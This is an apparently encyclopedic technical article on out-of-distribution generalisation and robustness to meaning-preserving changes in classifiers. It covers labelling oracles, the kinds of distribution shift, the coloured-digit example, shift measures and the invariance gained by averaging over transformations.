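# Out-of-distribution generalisation and robustness to changes that preserve meaning

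## Training distributions, test distributions and changes that preserve meaning

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct answers on data that come from a different probability distribution than its training data. A related property, robustness to meaning-preserving changes, is the ability to stay correct when someone alters an input without changing the correct answer, for instance by blurring a photograph or rewording a question. The two overlap because altered inputs are often unlike anything in the training data. But an input can also be unfamiliar because its content has changed so that a different answer is now correct, and a good model then changes its answer.

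### What a good test result guarantees

Most of the theory starts from supervised learning. A developer collects pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input such as a photograph and $y$ is its label, such as "cow". A training procedure uses these pairs to produce a function $f$ that assigns a label to any input. The standard assumption is that every pair comes independently from one fixed distribution $P$. One can think of $P$ as the process that produces labelled photographs, including which animals and backgrounds appear, which cameras are used, and how often.

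Under that assumption a test on fresh data is informative, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a doctoral thesis on why neural networks do well on unseen data, gives the textbook statement of how informative. Take $n$ test pairs from $P$ that played no part in training. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{err}_P(f) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

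where $\mathrm{err}_P(f)$ is the probability that $f$ mislabels a new input from $P$ and $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)$ is the share of the test pairs that it got wrong. With 10,000 test photographs and $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is about 0.014. A model with 5% test error then has, with 95% confidence, a true error below 6.4%.

To prove the guarantee, we fix $f$ and score each test pair 1 if $f$ gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The scores are independent, and each has mean $\mathrm{err}_P(f)$ because the pairs come from $P$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, the average score is unlikely to be far from this mean. If the photographs in actual use come from some other distribution $Q$, their scores have mean $\mathrm{err}_Q(f)$, which the test on $P$ does not bound.

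A guarantee can extend from $P$ to $Q$ if something more is known or assumed. Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *DC4L*, a method for undoing damage to images, prove that the error can rise by no more than the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to the same event. The set of inputs that $f$ gets wrong is one such event, so the result follows almost at once. This bound is probably of little use for photographs. A blurred picture hardly ever matches a sharp one pixel for pixel, so the distance between sharp and blurred photographs is close to its maximum of 1, and an error rate can never exceed 1 anyway. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) gives a bound that needs an additional assumption. According to its appendix, one can prove whether the assumption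 held only afterwards, with enough samples from the new distribution; by then, one could have measured the error directly.

Ordinary practice tends to hide differences between training and test distributions. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that the makers of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits, started with samples produced by different writers under different conditions, then shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling gives the two sets similar distributions, but it doesn't make a new writer's digits follow the same distribution.

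In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested an animal classifier without shuffling images between the training and test sets. The images came from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by movement or heat, at 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained the classifier on images from some of these locations. It mislabelled 19% of animal images taken at the same locations on other days, and 41% of those from new locations. The new surroundings are the likely cause of the difference, because the region was the same and the overall mix of species was similar. These error rates are for a 2018 network and are now out of date, but the data are still in use. *WildIng* (2026), a method for recognising wildlife across regions, uses them as one of its two test beds.

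### The labelling oracle

Deciding whether a change to an input matters requires a standard of correctness that also applies to inputs outside the data set. Theorists call this standard the labelling oracle, written $O$, an ideal judge that gives the correct answer for any input. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define it as a function from all possible images to the task's classes, plus a "garbage class", $\bot$, for images that fit no label. The oracle agrees with the labels on pairs from $P$, so $y = O(x)$. It also covers images that $P$ would never produce but that people could easily label.

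A change $T$ is then meaning-preserving when

$$O(T(x)) = O(x).$$

Papers differ on which inputs this must hold for. Lin and colleagues require the equation to hold for every input $x$. This is strict, because a moderate blur that does no harm to a close-up of a cow may erase a cow on the horizon. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) apply the test to one change of one input, and call the change a "nuisance" if the oracle's answer stays the same and "semantic" if it does not. The case-by-case version is more practical, since very few operations are harmless to every picture.

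"Meaning" here is shorthand for the correct answer to a particular task, so the same operation can preserve it for one task and change it for another. A cow turned upside down is still a cow, but a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Moving the cow to a beach doesn't change the answer if the question is which animal the picture shows, but it does if the question is where the picture was taken. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point by considering who might want to fool a model. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter. They can crop the video or re-film it off a television screen, because viewers don't need it to look identical to the original and will tolerate almost any change that leaves the fight watchable. The paper therefore separates indistinguishable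 changes from content-preserving ones, which are a much larger class. What counts as content depends on the application. A picture of a particular person must still show that person, whereas in other settings a picture of any cat is enough.

In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) note that test builders usually assume both that an edit preserves the meaning of the text and that it preserves the label. An edit that preserves the meaning usually preserves the label too, but an edit can also preserve the label while changing the meaning, for example by replacing one positive film review with another. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use a criterion tied to the task in *Brittlebench*, a test of how altered questions affect language models. An edit qualifies if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information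 needed to answer it.

Nobody has an oracle, so researchers rely on human labellers or language models instead. Tramèr and colleagues showed altered digits to human labellers and counted the correct answer as changed only if more than 70% of them agreed on a new label. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 examples of each kind of edit on each benchmark. For the edits most likely to do damage, such as typos and deleted words, three expert annotators also labelled 35 examples in each case. The edits preserved the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. A formula that measured similarity of meaning would take less effort to apply, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the task. If a distance always placed inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different ones, one could solve the task by giving each new input the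 label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

### One cow, four changes

Arjovsky and colleagues use a thought experiment that has become the standard illustration of the subject. Most photographs of cows are taken in green pastures, and most photographs of camels in deserts. A network trained on such pictures can do well by labelling green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel", but it will then fail on a cow on a sandy beach. Beery and colleagues had already found real cases. A commercial recognition service gave "cow" as its top label, with a confidence of 0.99, for cattle in an Alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal.

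Suppose a classifier with the labels "cow", "camel" and "horse" correctly labels a photograph of a cow in a pasture. If an editor blurs the photograph, the model should still answer "cow", at least until the blur is so heavy that people can't tell what the photograph shows and the oracle's answer becomes $\bot$. The model should also answer "cow" if the editor moves the cow to a beach. If the editor instead replaces the cow with a camel and leaves the pasture unchanged, the model should answer "camel", even though the green background still suggests a cow.

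The remaining change is to replace the cow with a tapir. None of the three labels is then correct, and the classifier should decline to answer or flag the picture as unknown. An ordinary classifier always outputs one of its labels, so it needs an additional mechanism to detect such inputs. Some formal treatments do not fully cover this case. The oracle of Jacobsen and colleagues has no garbage class for such inputs. Tramèr and colleagues include one, but they require a classifier to match the oracle only where the oracle assigns a real class.

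Whether an input is out of distribution and whether its meaning has changed are separate questions. Compared with a photograph of a cow in a pasture, a cow on a beach and a camel in a pasture are both rare under $P$, but only the camel calls for a new answer. An ordinary photograph of a camel in a desert also calls for a new answer, even though it is typical of the training data. A detector of unfamiliar inputs, however accurate, therefore could not determine when a model's answer should change.

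### Two errors

If the model was right about the original input, there are four possible outcomes once someone changes it.

| | Model's answer stays | Model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer stays** (cow on a beach) | Correct | Error: excessive sensitivity |
| **Correct answer changes** (cow edited into a camel) | Error: excessive invariance | Right to change, but the new answer may be wrong |

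Excessive sensitivity is the better-known error. It covers adversarial examples in the narrow sense, where an attacker alters an image too slightly for people to notice and the model's label changes. Excessive invariance is the opposite error, in which the content changes but the label does not. Jacobsen and colleagues found it in networks for both digits and photographs. A model in the bottom right cell can still be wrong. If it switches from "cow" to "horse" when the cow is replaced by a camel, it is right to change its answer, but the new answer is incorrect. Counting how often answers change is therefore no substitute for checking whether they are correct.

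The two errors in the table can also overlap. Jacobsen and colleagues show that a single misclassified input can count as either, depending on which input it is compared with. Suppose a model labels a photograph of a cow on a beach "camel". If someone made the picture by replacing the pasture behind a cow that the model had labelled correctly, the label changed when it should not have, which is excessive sensitivity. If someone made it by painting a cow over a camel on that beach, the label stayed the same when it should have changed, which is the opposite error. A test set that contains only the final pictures cannot distinguish the two errors, because each is defined by comparing two inputs.

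### Two measures of error

One way to measure how well a model copes is to take its average error under a new distribution $Q$:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f) = \Pr_{x \sim Q}\big[f(x) \neq O(x)\big].$$

The camera-trap figure of 41% estimates this quantity, with $Q$ as the images from new locations. The formula applies however $Q$ was produced, whether it contains photos of cows on beaches or edited images of camels, because the oracle scores each input afresh.

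The other measure is worst-case error. Let $S(x)$ be the set of versions of $x$ that a tester permits, the original included. Then

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{wc}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim P}\big[f(x') \neq y \ \text{ for at least one } x' \in S(x)\big].$$

An input counts as a failure if even one permitted manipulation makes the model wrong. This formula scores every version against the original label $y$, so it is fair only if everything in $S(x)$ preserves the meaning. If the set included the camel edit, a model that correctly answered "camel" would be marked wrong.

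Worst-case error is never lower than the average error under any single permitted manipulation, and can be far higher. If three manipulations each cause errors on a different tenth of the inputs, the average error is 10% under each manipulation and the worst-case error is 30%. Some researchers measure a quantity between these two. Arjovsky and colleagues average the error within each of many environments, such as places or recording conditions, and aim to make the largest of these averages small. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, look for the single manipulation that causes the most errors when applied to every image. Their digit classifiers were 99.3% accurate on clean images and withstood many random combinations of three colour and contrast adjustments. However, a search through 10,000 such combinations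 found one that cut accuracy to 16%, and an evolutionary search, which recombines the most damaging candidates, reached 12% with a tenth as many trials. Volpi and Murino relied on mild adjustments to keep the digits legible and did not impose the oracle's condition during the search, so some of that drop might come from digits that people would also struggle to read.

Results of this kind depend heavily on what the tester permits. The manipulations in common use fall into a handful of families:

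- **Bounded pixel noise:** the tester may alter the pixel values in any pattern, as long as the total change, by some measure of distance, stays below a limit $\varepsilon$.
- **Corruptions:** these imitate poor recording conditions, such as blur, snow or random speckle, usually at several levels of severity.
- **Geometric changes:** the tester rotates, shifts or crops the image.
- **Style changes:** colours, contrast or background differ while the object stays the same, and in text the counterpart is a different manner of writing.
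- **Rewording:** the tester adds typos, substitutes synonyms or paraphrases a whole sentence.

Within the last family, researchers long neglected paraphrase. Li and colleagues say this was because reliably accurate paraphrases were hard to generate. Language models have since made this easier. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases, then had human annotators and a model check them.

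## Kinds of distribution shift and their conflicting definitions

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the distribution changes. The joint probability of an input $X$ and its label $Y$ factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

The first product corresponds to sampling a photograph and then finding its label, and the second corresponds to picking an animal and then sampling a photograph of it. If $Q$ is the new distribution, each kind of shift is defined by which factors of $Q$ still match those of $P$.

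### Covariate, label and concept shift

**Covariate shift** means that $Q(X) \neq P(X)$ while $Q(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid X)$. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. If a camera-trap project starts recording more at night, it collects a different mix of pictures, but any given picture has the same label as before.

Under covariate shift, old test data can still tell us the new error rate:

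$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f) = \sum_x Q(x)\Pr(f(x) \neq Y \mid x) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\Pr(f(x) \neq Y \mid x).$$

We therefore weight each old test pair by $Q(x)/P(x)$. If night pictures made up 10% of the old data and make up 50% of the new, each old night picture gets a weight of 5 and each old day picture a weight of 5/9. The method fails for inputs that $P$ never produces, because computing their weight would require dividing by zero. Arjovsky and colleagues argue more generally that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a model to work on inputs outside the range that its training environments cover.

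**Label shift** means that $Q(Y) \neq P(Y)$ while $Q(X \mid Y) = P(X \mid Y)$. Camels become more common, say, but photographs of camels look as they did. Bayes' rule then gives

$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,Q(y)/P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)\,Q(y')/P(y')}.$$

Suppose cows and camels were equally common in training, and a dim silhouette was a cow with probability 0.75. In a region where only 10% of the animals are cows, the weight for "cow" is $0.75 \times 0.1/0.5 = 0.15$ and the weight for "camel" is $0.25 \times 0.9/0.5 = 0.45$. Normalising these weights gives a probability of 0.25 that the same silhouette is a cow. If a photograph is clear enough that $P(y \mid x)$ is already 0 or 1, the formula doesn't change it. When this holds for every input, the label shift is also a covariate shift.

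**Concept shift** means that $Q(Y \mid X) \neq P(Y \mid X)$. For example, when a forum tightens its rules, some comments that moderators would have labelled acceptable last year now count as violations. The silhouette example also fits this definition, so label shift and concept shift overlap unless a writer adds further conditions, such as a fixed $P(X)$.

New classes fit badly into this scheme. If tapirs first appear at test time, $P(\text{tapir}) = 0$ in the training data, and Bayes' rule again requires dividing by zero. Some surveys count new classes as concept shift, while researchers in OOD detection, which aims to flag unfamiliar inputs, call them semantic shift.

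### One word for opposite things

Detection papers contrast "semantic shift", where the classes are new, with "covariate shift", by which they loosely mean that familiar classes look different. *ImageNet-OOD*, a data set for testing detectors, follows this usage by including new classes while keeping other differences from the training photographs small. But *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023), another detection paper, lists "semantic shifts" alongside corruptions as transformations that don't change an image's label. The term can therefore refer either to a photograph of a new animal, such as a tapir, or to an edited photograph of a cow that keeps its label.

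The second usage is common in work on adversarial examples, where a "semantic transformation" is often a rotation or a recolouring. "Semantic" here means that the attacker changes a property people could name, such as angle or hue, instead of a pattern of pixel values. The correct answer usually stays the same, but the term doesn't imply this.

*Raising the Bar* uses "distribution shift" only for cases where $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ does not, which is the textbook definition of covariate shift. A reader who takes the phrase to mean any change in $P(X,Y)$ will think that results about it apply more widely than they do.

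"OOD generalisation" has competing definitions as well. One of them grows out of the study of adversarial examples. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a survey of that field, define an adversarial perturbation as the solution $r$ of

$$\min_r\; c(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) \neq f(x), \quad r \in \mathcal{C},$$

where $c$ is a cost, such as the size of the change, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of changes that the attacker may use. The formula compares the model's new answer with its old one and never mentions the correct answer. Only a suitable choice of $\mathcal{C}$ can ensure that the change preserves the meaning. For tiny pixel changes this is rarely a concern, but the survey also discusses perturbations outside the usual distance limits as a route to a more general kind of robustness. If we widen $\mathcal{C}$ to include every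 change that retains the meaning, we get a broad definition of OOD generalisation: staying correct under all such changes.

Taken literally, that definition asks for perfection. If "retains the meaning" means "has the same correct answer", replacing one cow with another is a permitted change, and so is replacing the whole photograph with any other photograph of a cow. The permitted versions of $x$ are then

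$$S(x) = \{x' : O(x') = O(x)\},$$

and the worst-case error is zero only if the model is right about essentially every possible image of every class that occurs in $P$. In practice, therefore, researchers who use the definition have to settle on a list of operations, and their results hold for that list.

Other definitions, such as Arjovsky and colleagues' worst case over many environments, are stated in terms of distributions and don't require an original image to alter. The camera-trap test from new locations fits such a definition easily but fits one based on altering images poorly, because its pictures show different animals in different places rather than edited versions of the old pictures. The mix of species may differ too.

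*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) separates both definitions from detection. Its examples of ordinary shifts are images from different hospitals and machines, lane markings in different cities, and speech in different accents. A useful model should answer correctly in all these cases. A detector may accurately flag a Scottish speaker as unfamiliar, but that does not transcribe the speech.

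### Farquhar and Gal's critique

Under the broadest definition, data are out of distribution whenever $Q \neq P$. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, call this "difference-in-distribution" and criticise it. They worry that researchers might mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

If a classifier gets even one input wrong, its error is 100% under a test distribution $Q$ that produces only that input. No imperfect classifier can therefore generalise to every distribution that differs from the training distribution $P$, so a claim that a method "improves OOD generalisation" means little unless its author says which distributions it covers.

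The definition also covers differences that should cause no trouble. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with $P$ a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $Q$ a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The two differ greatly, yet every number that $Q$ is likely to produce lies where $P$ is densest. The average log-density under $P$ is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[x^2],$$

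which is about $-1.42$ for data from $P$ and $-0.92$ for data from $Q$. By this measure the new data look more typical of the training distribution than the training data do. The difference shows up only in the collection as a whole, so examining one number at a time would not reveal it.

Farquhar and Gal instead distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. The running examples suggest one possible reading of these names. Blurred copies of the training photographs come from a transformed distribution, because someone has altered existing data. Camera-trap pictures from a new location come from a related one. For a classifier that knows only cows, camels and horses, tapirs belong to the complement, which is everything the training distribution leaves out. Images of pure random noise, made only to test the model, would be synthetic. Success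 on one type is weak evidence of success on the others, since a network that classifies blurred photographs correctly may have no way to recognise a tapir as new. They also provide a template for researchers to state the scope of the shift they consider.

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, had already objected to the habit of treating any other data set as OOD. They want detection tests to concentrate on differences that are semantic for a specified context, such as object recognition. This seems right for detection, but as a general definition of OOD it would exclude blurred photographs and new camera locations, which cause real errors. Farquhar and Gal's approach of naming each type of shift has the advantage of including them.

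### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes two numbers to measure how far two data sets differ, which the name of a shift alone doesn't show. It assumes that two groups of hidden features produce each input. $Z_1$ contains the features that determine the label, such as an aeroplane's shape, and $Z_2$ contains those that don't, such as its colour or whether it is in the air. It also assumes that there is no label shift and that the labelling rule is the same in both data sets.

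Let $p$ and $q$ be the probability functions of the training and test data. Ye and colleagues divide the values of the $Z_2$ features into a set $\mathcal{S}$, whose members occur in only one of the two data sets, and a set $\mathcal{T}$, whose members occur in both. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

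Ye and colleagues measure diversity shift and correlation shift, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Diversity shift, $D_{\mathrm{div}}$, measures how much of each data set has features that the other lacks. If 20% of training photographs have backgrounds that never occur in the test set, and 60% of test photographs have backgrounds that never occur in the training set, then $D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.4$. Correlation shift, $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$, measures how much the link between shared features and labels changes. It weights each feature by the square root of the product of its probabilities in the two sets, which gives little weight to features that are rare in either. Ye and colleagues accept that other formulas would be viable.

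Neither $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ nor $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ detects a covariate shift that only changes how often familiar features appear. Suppose night pictures rise from 10% to 50% of the data and the time of day has no connection with the species. Night occurs in both sets, so it adds nothing to $D_{\mathrm{div}}$, and $p(y \mid z) = q(y \mid z)$, so it adds nothing to $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$. Both measures are zero although $P(X)$ has changed a great deal. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which tests a family of interpretable models under diversity and correlation shift, is therefore only partly right to describe diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

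To estimate diversity shift and correlation shift from real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which data set an example comes from, given the image and its label. They take the network's internal features, eight numbers per image, estimate how densely each data set fills that eight-dimensional space, and apply the formulas. Two random halves of the same data score 0.00 on both measures. Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images, split by location, score 0.92 for diversity and 0.00 for correlation. A set of celebrity faces in which hair colour is correlated with gender during training scores 0.02 for diversity and 0.29 for correlation. ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the photograph benchmark ImageNet, has an estimated correlation shift of 0.49, even though people can hardly see a difference between the two. The estimates are rough. Tissue slides from different hospitals have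 an estimated diversity shift of 1.07, with a standard error of 0.80, when the true value can't exceed 1.

Ye and colleagues compared 15 training methods designed for OOD generalisation with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method, which minimises average error on the training data. No method consistently beat ERM on both the four data sets dominated by diversity shift and the three dominated by correlation shift, and those that beat it in one group did no better than ERM in the other. The experiments used small networks that are now dated, but they offer a plausible reason why methods with good published results often fail on other researchers' benchmarks.

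### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built the best-known example of correlation shift from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped a random 25% of these labels. The shape of a digit therefore predicts its final label 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits to match their final labels, red for 1 and green for 0, in 80% of the first training set, 90% of the second, and only 10% of the test set.

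*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two binary variables, its colour and the group its shape belongs to. Exact calculation is then easy if we also assume that the two groups of digits are equally common, which is nearly true.

Colour is the feature that does not determine the label. Both colours occur in every set, so $\mathcal{S}$ is empty and $D_{\mathrm{div}} = 0$. To find the correlation shift between the second training set and the test set, note that each colour has probability $\frac{1}{2}$ in both. A red digit has label 1 with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in the test. The gap is 0.8 for label 1 and 0.8 for label 0, which makes 1.6, and green gives the same. Hence

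$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1.6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1.6\right) = 0.8.$$

The answer for the first training set is 0.7. The correlation shift in this example is the change in how often colour agrees with the label. Shape contributes nothing to the shift because it predicts the label equally well everywhere.

Ye and colleagues ran their estimator on versions of this data set with a single training set in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. The table compares their estimates with exact values, calculated assuming that 25% of the labels are flipped, as in the original.

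| Colour agrees with label in test set | Exact $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$, colour alone | Exact $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$, colour and shape as one feature | Estimate by Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The estimates are in the right order but fall below the definition's values for colour alone. They agree closely with the values for colour and shape together, probably because the network's features mix the two. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some of the features may determine the label, but argue that these do no harm because their relation to the label is stable. That is true of shape by itself, but combining shape with colour lowers the total.

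The gap can be much larger for photographs. In their version of NICO, a set of animals and vehicles in various scenes, the training pictures on snow show 30 animals and 790 vehicles, while the test pictures on snow show 90 animals and 10 vehicles. The other scenes have similar reversals. Counting by scene alone gives a correlation shift of 0.86, but the estimate is 0.24. Animals are easy to tell from vehicles, so features that capture the object along with the scene would pull the estimate towards zero. The estimates are probably better for telling which kind of shift dominates than for measuring its size.

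In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment on the coloured digits, a network trained in the ordinary way (ERM) reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets but 17.1% on the test set, where guessing would give 50%. The network relied on colour, which agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training data, compared with 75% for shape. The same kind of network trained on grey versions of the digits scored 73.0% on the test set.

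### A harmless change that is not a covariate shift

Suppose someone swaps red and green on every image in the second training set. Colour now agrees with the label 10% of the time, so the altered images follow the test distribution. The swap doesn't change any digit's shape, so a labelling oracle asked whether an image shows a low or a high digit gives the same answer before and after. For that question, the swap preserves the meaning of every image.

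It also changes $P(Y \mid X)$. Take a green 7 in the second training set. The combination of label 1, a high digit and green has a relative weight of $0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.075$. The combination of label 0, a high digit and green has a weight of $0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.225$. The probability of label 1 is therefore $0.075/0.3 = 0.25$. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Probability that the label is 1 | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
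|---|---|---|---|
| Red 7 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Green 7 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Red 3 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Green 3 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

By the textbook definitions this is a concept shift, so a change can preserve the meaning of every input without being a covariate shift. To see why, let $T$ be any reversible change that keeps each example's label, and let $Q$ be the distribution after applying it. An image $x$ in the new data used to be $T^{-1}(x)$, which gives

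$$Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid T^{-1}(x)).$$

This equals $P(y \mid x)$ only if $x$ and $T^{-1}(x)$ have the same label probabilities in the training data. The coloured digits don't meet this condition, because a green 7 and a red 7 have very different probabilities of having label 1.

The result depends on the flipped labels. Without them, every 7 would have label 1, whatever its colour, and $P(Y \mid X)$ would be the same in all three sets. The swap would then be an ordinary covariate shift. A network that had learned to rely on colour would still fail, because $P(Y \mid \text{colour})$ would still reverse. A shift is called "covariate" when $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same for the whole image $X$, but a model may use only part of the image.

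Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, use a more general condition, which requires some representation $\Phi(X)$, a summary of the input, for which $P(Y \mid \Phi(X))$ stays the same everywhere. Covariate shift is the special case where $\Phi$ keeps the entire input. For the coloured digits, $\Phi$ has to keep the shape and discard the colour. For comparison, they also built a covariate-shift version of the digits, in which the link between colour and label comes from which images the data set includes.

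Random label flips are artificial, but real images often don't determine their labels either. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of an X-ray labelled with the result of the patient's tumour biopsy. If the X-ray leaves the diagnosis uncertain, anything else that correlates with the diagnosis affects $P(Y \mid X)$. Ahuja and colleagues cite COVID-19 detectors that relied on where a chest X-ray came from rather than on the state of the lungs. Replacing one hospital's markings with another's could change the probability that an X-ray belongs to a sick patient, even though it wouldn't change the patient's diagnosis. Arjovsky and colleagues expect $P(Y \mid X)$ to be much more stable when people label images by looking at them and agree on the labels.

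### Where one class ends

Most of these definitions need a line between images that still show a cow and images that do not. Suppose an artist makes 1,001 pictures, $x_0$ to $x_{1000}$, that turn a cow into a horse so gradually that nobody can distinguish any picture from the next. It seems safe to assume that two indistinguishable pictures have the same correct answer. But then

$$O(x_0) = O(x_1) = \dots = O(x_{1000}),$$

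and the horse is a cow. This is a sorites paradox, after the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand that remains a heap whenever someone removes a single grain. As long as the oracle gives one definite answer for every picture, it has to switch somewhere, and at that point an invisible change alters the correct answer.

The problem remains with a garbage class $\bot$, which puts an interval of unclassifiable pictures between cow and horse, because the first of these pictures looks just like the last clear cow. A voting rule also leaves a sharp line. Under Tramèr and colleagues' 70% rule, pictures with 69% and 71% agreement would get different verdicts.

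One could instead keep all the labellers' votes. Let $\pi_x(y)$ be the share of labellers who give $x$ the label $y$. These shares can change smoothly as a picture changes from a cow to a horse. A model's error on $x$ becomes $1 - \pi_x(f(x))$, the chance that it disagrees with a randomly chosen labeller. If labellers split evenly between cow and horse, either answer has an error of 0.5. This works for average error, but worst-case error needs a definite set of permitted changes, so the tester still has to choose a cutoff.

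OOD detection has the same difficulty. Its benchmarks usually count an image as out of distribution if its label is missing from the training set. For a classifier trained on cows, camels and horses, a tapir is clearly new, but it is less clear whether a mule, which is half horse, or a yak, which looks much like a shaggy cow, should count as new. Specifying a context, as Ahmed and Courville suggest, settles some of these cases. A yak is a new class for a livestock inspector who has to record species, but perhaps not for a driver-assistance system that has to brake for large animals. Other cases remain unclear even in a specified context, since the inspector will also meet crosses between yaks and cattle.

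A benchmark can sort test images into grades by how far their content and their appearance each lie from the training data, and report a detector's results for each grade. This avoids a single cutoff between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, but it requires a measure of distance in content. Tramèr and colleagues' proof applies here, because a perfect measure would already solve the classification task. A practical substitute is to use distances from a model trained on images and captions, but that model's mistakes then affect the grades. A detector built on the same model would share those mistakes and might score too high on the benchmark.

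## Why a model should ignore changes that leave the meaning alone

Suppose a model $f$ agrees with the labelling oracle $O$ on every input, and a change $T$ preserves the meaning of $x$. Then

$$f(T(x)) = O(T(x)) = O(x) = f(x).$$

A perfect model is therefore invariant to every change that leaves the oracle's answer the same. A model with this invariance is not necessarily perfect, since one that answers "cow" to every input is invariant to every change but useless.

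For an imperfect model, the same reasoning gives a test that needs no labels. If $f(x)$ and $f(T(x))$ differ, they can't both be the one correct answer, so at least one is wrong. When $T$ preserves the meaning of every input from $P$, this implies

$$\Pr\big[f(x) \neq f(T(x))\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_P(f) + \mathrm{err}_{T(P)}(f),$$

where $T(P)$ is the distribution of the changed inputs. If a classifier changes its answer on 12% of photographs when someone blurs them, its error rates on sharp and blurred photographs add up to at least 12%, and at least one of them is 6% or more.

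This doesn't yet show that we should force an imperfect model to be invariant, because we could remove every disagreement by giving both versions the wrong answer. Averaging also removes the disagreements, but it comes with a guarantee about the error.

### Averaging over the versions of an input

Let $G$ be a finite group of transformations. This is a finite set of reversible operations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each operation, and the result of performing any two in succession. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are an example. Assume that every operation in $G$ preserves the meaning, and let $F(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the labels. The averaged model is

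$$\bar F(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} F(gx).$$

It gives the same output for every version of an input. If $h$ is in $G$, then as $g$ runs through the group, $gh$ also runs through the whole group once, so

$$\bar F(hx) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} F(ghx) = \bar F(x).$$

Now let $\ell(F(x), y)$ be a loss that is convex in the model's output. Jensen's inequality then applies, so the loss of an average of outputs is at most the average of their losses. The usual log loss, $-\ln$ of the probability given to the correct label, is convex in this sense. Write $R_h(F) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(F(hx), y)$ for the expected loss when someone applies $h$ to every input. For every $h$ in $G$,

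$$R_h(\bar F) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\bar F(x), y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} R_g(F) \;\le\; \max_{g \in G} R_g(F).$$

The equality comes from invariance, and the first inequality from Jensen's inequality. The second inequality holds because an average can't exceed its largest term. So the averaged model has the same expected loss under every transformation, and this loss is no higher than the original model's highest expected loss under any of them.

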